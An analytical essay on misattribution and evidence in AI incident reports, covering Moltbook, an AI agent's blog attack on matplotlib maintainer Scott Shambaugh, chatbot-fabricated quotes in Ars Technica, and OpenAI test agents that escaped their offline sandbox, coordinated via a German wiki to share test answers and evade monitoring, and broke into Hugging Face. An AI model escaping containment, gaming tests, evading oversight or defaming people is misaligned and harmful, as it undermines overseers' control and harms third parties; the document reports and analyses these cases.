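The AI-written sources were mostly on sites that the tools rarely cited. The 25 most-cited websites, which included Wikipedia and several government sites, accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-written sources. Two-thirds of the websites with any AI-written source had just one. Publishing in volume could work here, because a site with thousands of narrow pages can match thousands of unusual questions even if no one with an audience notices it.

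Acutus seems to have had this in mind. Its settings allowed programs from particular AI companies to read the site, and a file intended for language models described the site as "independent journalism". Johnston doesn't report any search tool citing Acutus, but a chatbot that cited it might have repeated an attack on an AI safety group to someone who had never heard of the site.

The audit covered only text, and none of its subjects was AI risk. It also didn't check whether the AI-written sources were accurate or how many people read answers based on them, so it shows that AI text gets into the answers but not that false claims spread this way. I expect the danger to be greatest just after a new AI safety incident, when reliable pages about it are scarce and a model can write dozens of pages within minutes, but nobody has measured this.

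### Volume, distribution and concealment

Distribution explains the difference in readership between Acutus and Shumer better than volume or concealment does. Acutus published 94 articles and hid its AI authorship for longer than Shumer did, but hardly anyone read it. Shumer published one essay under his own name, and people with large audiences argued about it within days. The two also differed in quality and subject, so this comparison alone can't show that distribution made the difference.

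Similar human warnings about AI have also reached audiences of very different sizes. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares public warnings by three researchers who left AI companies. Jan Leike's post in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 got about 1 million in two days, and Jacob Coxon's in September 2026 got more than 100 million within days. Because these are single posts, volume can't explain a hundredfold difference in views.

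Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had prepared people for Coxon's message. Several of Coxon's former colleagues also publicly supported him. But Sharma's post and Shumer's essay appeared in the same month, and Shumer's essay got about 70 times as many views in its first two days. The public mood can't explain that difference, but a practical essay about jobs may interest more people than a resignation.

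Luck probably matters too. In an information cascade, people copy others instead of relying on their own judgement. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each reader's own impression is right 60% of the time. Two people independently judge it true and share it. A third thinks it looks false, but with two impressions against one, the odds are still 1.5 to 1 that it is true (1.5 × 1.5 / 1.5), so the third shares it as well. Later readers who reason the same way will also share it. If the claim is false, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two readers both judge it true and start a cascade.

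Someone with a few fake accounts could supply those first two endorsements. It would then be very important to hide that one person controlled the accounts, but not that AI wrote the posts. Johnston says an anonymous account used AI-generated posts to make opposition to him look like a popular movement.

Reaching real audiences is expensive. Taylor Lorenz reported, as quoted in *Obsolete*, that marketing agencies working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. A model can write an article for almost nothing, so the price suggests that campaigns are short of audiences rather than text.

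An account doesn't always need a large following to spread AI-generated claims. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, compared AI-generated posts with other misleading posts that users had flagged through X's Community Notes. The AI-generated posts tended to come from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral. This evidence is mainly about images and video, which people can recognise as fake more easily than they can recognise AI wording. Text can also spread as an image, as it did in the viral screenshots from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

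Knowing that AI wrote a post could still limit its spread. In experiments, AI labels made people only slightly less willing to share headlines, but small effects can compound as a post is reshared. If each share leads to an average of 0.95 more, one share produces a total of 20, including the first (1 / (1 − 0.95)). If a label made every reader 3% less likely to share, the total would fall to about 13. If each share led to only 0.5 more, the same label would lower the total from 2 to 1.94. Concealing AI authorship may therefore make a large difference only to the few posts that are close to going viral.

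The known cases may also understate how much concealment helps. Johnston caught Acutus because its operators left their tools in public view, and Shumer told people he had used AI. A more careful operation whose AI-written articles nobody suspected would not appear in this evidence, even if millions of people had read them.

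## AI incidents credited to the wrong author

Readers can misidentify an author even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Misattribution means crediting words or actions to the wrong source, and it can happen in four ways in reports about AI.

| Error | Example | Would a perfect text detector reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human words taken for an AI's | Someone types a threat and posts it from an AI agent's account | Yes |
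| AI words taken for a human's | A chatbot writes an email signed by an invented reporter | Yes |
| Invented quotations credited to a real person | A chatbot makes up a remark and a journalist prints it | Not reliably, because people also use AI to draft real statements |
| An operator's instructions taken for an AI's own initiative | Someone tells an agent to attack a critic, and readers think the agent decided to | No, because AI wrote the words either way |

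The last error can change what an AI safety incident means. The text could be the same whether a person told the agent to attack, which is misuse of a tool, or nobody did, which means the agent acted in a way its operator didn't intend.

Acutus's invented reporter is one example of AI-written text passing for a human's. Another comes from a covert Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI found the activity on only one platform, with no evidence that it had spread further. OpenAI also said much of the material the operation drew on was legitimate, so showing who wrote such a post doesn't refute its complaint.

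### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model use online accounts and act on a schedule. Over 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some posts declared humanity obsolete, and others seemed to show agents inventing a language that people couldn't understand. People shared screenshots on social media as evidence of the agents' intentions, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", as Li recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026).

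But the site did not keep people out. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read its database, which showed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. 404 Media reported that the same flaw let a person post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, looked for the sources of several viral screenshots and found that they either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

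These discoveries discredited particular screenshots but couldn't show how much of the site's activity people were directing. Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to estimate this from when agents posted. The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over the first fourteen days.

OpenClaw wakes each agent at set intervals, in a cycle called a heartbeat. Moltbook's instructions set the interval at four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, whereas a person can prompt it at any moment. For each agent, Li measured the time between one post and the next and calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV):

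CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval

Suppose one agent posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, and another at intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 12 and 6 hours. Both average four hours between posts, but the standard deviation is about 0.63 hours for the first agent and 4.5 hours for the second. Dividing by the mean gives CoVs of 0.16 and 1.13.

| CoV | Li's category | Agents | Share |
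|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3–0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5–1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0–2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li counts agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. By these cutoffs, 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts are autonomous and 54.8% are human-influenced. The other 82% of agents in the data posted too rarely to classify, so the 1,510 that Li calls autonomous are only 2.7% of the total.

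To find out where the viral posts came from, Li searched for the earliest post on each of six themes and checked the timing of its author's posts. The site went offline on 31 January because of the security flaw, and when it returned on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reasoned that themes that depended on human effort would then fade, and so compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

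| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| A joke religion about crustaceans | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Stories about "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
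| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Li concluded that people had driven the viral stories, since none of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous agent.

### Weak points of the posting-time method

The evidence for that conclusion about where viral posts came from is weak. Li could measure the timing of only four of the six first authors, and none of the four was in the autonomous group. Only 15.3% of the 9,838 agents were in that group, so four agents picked at random would have a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including none from it.

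The autonomous group may itself be too small, because an agent can wake up and decide not to post. If it posts at each heartbeat with probability *q*, independently of what it did before, then

CoV = √(1 − *q*)

An agent that posts at half its heartbeats has a CoV of 0.71, which Li would call mixed even if no person ever intervened. Its CoV would fall below 0.5 only if it posted at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats.

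The shutdown could have distorted the results even more. Li removed intervals under one second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. An agent that posts exactly every four hours might have 19 normal intervals and one gap of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown. Its average interval would be 6 hours, with a standard deviation of 8.7 hours and a CoV of 1.45, so a perfectly regular agent would count as human-influenced. By the start and end times in the paper, the site was offline for almost 68 hours, which would raise the CoV to about 1.9.

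This also undermines the study's main check on its method. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people had returned first. But any account that posted both before the shutdown and soon after the restart has a long gap in its record, which would make its timing look irregular whether a person or an agent controlled it. Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes the opposite, that autonomous agents resumed before people did.

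The first poster's timing was inconclusive, so Li's verdict on the anti-human posts depends on their decline after the restart, from 0.43% of content to 0.06%. Posts about "my human" also declined nearly fourfold, though Li attributes those posts to the site's suggestions. The anti-human posts could have declined because humans had been directing them, but also because a fad passed or because owners abandoned their agents. Three-quarters of the agents that Li had classed as autonomous in the first part of the study posted nothing afterwards.

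The search for first authors was crude too. It counted any post containing "humans are" as anti-human, so "humans are kind" would count. The first post in the consciousness category discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. The earliest match for a keyword may not be the post people later shared, or even one that influenced it.

Li acknowledges other limits. Li had no posts of known origin on which to test the method, and timing was unrelated to promotional language or to the kind of account that owned the agent. An owner could also make an agent look autonomous by scheduling prompts every four hours. Li relied heavily on AI tools to finish the study in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain.

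Timing gives better evidence of coordination between accounts. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li collected in the first part of the study, and they posted nearly all of those comments on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Four agents acting independently would be unlikely to keep commenting so close together, but the timing doesn't show who was running them.

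Li was right that the viral posts were poor evidence of machine intent, but the study doesn't establish that people wrote or requested them. A separate paper, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), found that Moltbook's agents hardly adapted to one another and never developed a stable consensus, which counts against a coordinated plot whoever wrote the posts.

A text detector would have added little, because an agent's post about replacing humanity would be AI-written whether or not its owner had asked for it. The most useful evidence was the original posts, or their absence, and the records of who controlled the accounts. To find out whether an agent had acted alone, researchers would also have needed the owner's messages to it.

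### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Two weeks after Moltbook opened, an apparent AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python. An account called crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, had submitted a small change to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project required a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set the task aside for beginners. The account responded with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

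The post was about 1,100 words long and named Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he called it "self-evident" that an AI had generated and uploaded the text, but he couldn't tell whether someone had told it to. He estimated that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion.

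The first useful evidence came from activity records on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, which showed that the account was active for 59 hours without a long break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. Shambaugh notes that the attack came eight hours in. People need sleep, so a program was almost certainly running the account. But a person could have typed "write a post attacking him" in a few seconds, and that private message wouldn't appear in GitHub's public records.

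Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. In the statement Shambaugh published, the operator said they usually replied to the agent in five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. After the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to "act more professional".

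The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" if it was right. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. The operator said they didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared, and OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file. The agent may therefore have written some of what looks like the operator's instructions.

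Shambaugh considered three explanations:

- The agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval (75%).
- The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it (20%).
- There was no agent, and a person wrote the post or generated it in an ordinary chat session (5%).

These are his personal estimates. He based the first partly on how quickly the account had researched and published long posts, and on the contrast between its polished prose and the operator's misspelled statement. However, the operator is anonymous, had a motive to play down their role and could have invented the file. Their statement also contains the words "I did tell it what to say", apparently because a "not" is missing.

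Even a detector that never made a mistake would barely change these odds. Suppose a person typed the post by hand in half the cases covered by the third explanation. A result of "AI-written" would then raise the probability that the agent acted alone from 75% to about 77%. A complete log of the operator's messages would be far more informative. If a log without any order to attack were ten times as likely under the first explanation as under the others, finding such a log would raise the probability to about 97%.

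Shambaugh had no such log. The operator had switched between models from several companies, and said the purpose was to keep any one company from seeing everything the agent was doing. Each company might have part of the record, and the edit history of the personality file could show who had added the combative lines.

Shambaugh's discussion also contains a small misattribution. He cites an early Tsinghua study for the claim that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, though he says it's unclear how humans were involved. The figure appears to be Li's 54.8%, which is a share of the agents with enough posts to classify, not of activity. It also includes agents whose owners merely prompted them.

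### The quotations in Ars Technica

On 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack. It quoted Shambaugh's blog, but he had never written those words. His blog blocked AI programs, and he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations instead.

Ars Technica's editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, confirmed that an AI tool had fabricated quotes in one of the site's articles, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* says the site replaced the article with an apology two days after publication. Ars Technica later dismissed its senior AI reporter, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed. The OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry that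 is partly AI-generated, names the tools involved as ChatGPT and an experimental program based on Claude Code.

A detector would have been a poor way to catch the mistake. One of the invented passages is 31 words long, and Pangram does not assess texts under 50 words. A detector might have correctly flagged a longer passage, but it might also have flagged a genuine statement that Shambaugh had drafted with a chatbot. The 31-word passage sounded plausible, because it warned that AI agents could research people and publish stories about them at scale, which is close to what Shambaugh had argued.

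Anyone could have found the error in minutes by searching his blog for the quoted words or by asking him. He was unusually likely to notice it because he was following coverage of his own case. Ars Technica readers had less reason to check, because respected publications normally verify quotations before printing them.

The retraction caused another misunderstanding. Ars Technica first said that the article had not met its standards, and Shambaugh reports that some people took this to mean the attack itself hadn't happened. He asked the site to state exactly what was false. A vague correction makes it easier for someone to dismiss the true parts of a story along with the invented ones, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

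### Incidents that AI companies confirmed

One of the most alarming stories about AI agents in 2026 was true, and the companies involved documented it themselves. People who remember Moltbook might assume that such stories are usually false.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had traced the attack but did not know which model was behind it. It suggested that it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had carried out the attack, according to Fortune (2026).

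OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the incident happened. The company was testing the hacking abilities of several models, mainly an unreleased research model, with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, but they reached the internet through software that OpenAI used to install packages. They also used that software as a message board. Some then broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their test questions.

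OpenAI says that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". People had told the agents to solve hacking problems but not to attack Hugging Face, and the agents' recorded reasoning supports this distinction. One agent noted that using a leaked password against an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to looking for a solution. Shambaugh's case lacks a comparable record of both the task and the steps that led away from it.

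The case rests on more than OpenAI's word. Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and OpenAI had little reason to invent such an embarrassing admission. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also published a 91-page analysis. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an independent review found about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged messages and files.

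Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to examine only 7 to 13 July. The agents had first used the message board in May, and OpenAI didn't connect them to the attack until 20 July. For events outside that week, readers depend more on OpenAI's own report.

Outsiders discovered another incident that OpenAI had kept quiet. Its agents had used DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, to share test answers and ways to avoid monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers known as the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The wiki's moderator had noticed what looked like spam on 2 June, and Business Today (2026) reports that he spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages.

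The agents had used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a username. Server logs were better evidence. NDTV reports that most of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI and many other companies use. OpenAI settled the question by acknowledging that its agents had written to several websites. In its statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes in full, the company said it hadn't announced the incident because it considered it similar to behaviour it had already disclosed.

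Researchers soon linked the agents to more sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits to the wiki, in which agents left links to help one another with tasks. In that report, the connection to OpenAI was still an inference from the agents' behaviour, so it is less certain for these sites than for the ones the company confirmed.

Even true incidents are sometimes misreported. The wiki activity began in May 2026. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, and another in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. Someone who saw both might think there had been two incidents, or that the story was unreliable. The wiki's edit history would show the right date.

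Some discrepancies are harmless. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) gives both 15,000 edits and about 18,000 posts. The larger figure covers all the sites the researchers examined and includes posts that may not have come from agents.

None of this shows what share of alarming reports is true. Journalists covered these cases because they were unusual, and nobody seems to have checked a representative sample.

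### Evidence for each kind of claim

A report about an AI agent usually makes several claims at once, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that could confirm it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's account published this post | The original page or an independent archive | Someone else may have had access to the account |
| This person runs the agent | A private code that they then post from the agent's account | It doesn't show what they told the agent |
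| This person said these words | The original text, a recording or the person quoted | People sometimes deny real remarks |
| Nobody told the agent to do it | Its full instructions, messages and file history | The operator may have edited them |
| The agent broke into a system | Records from both the attacker and the victim | Companies choose what to publish |

When Shambaugh was looking for the agent's operator, he asked anyone claiming the agent to send him a unique code privately and then post the same code from one of its accounts. A hoaxer without access to those accounts couldn't post the code. The test would have been much weaker on Moltbook before the shutdown, when the exposed database let outsiders post as any agent.

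Records are most convincing when independent parties hold them. The agent's blog and the operator's statement gave nearly identical versions of the personality file, but the operator could have controlled both, so their agreement is weak evidence. Hugging Face and OpenAI held separate records of the same attack, so anyone inventing it would have had to fake both sets or persuade both companies to lie.

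Ordinary readers can't inspect server logs, but they can check whether a report says who inspected them. If a report shows a screenshot of an agent threatening humanity but doesn't link to the original or say what the agent's owner had asked for, readers can't tell who wrote the threat or whose idea it was.
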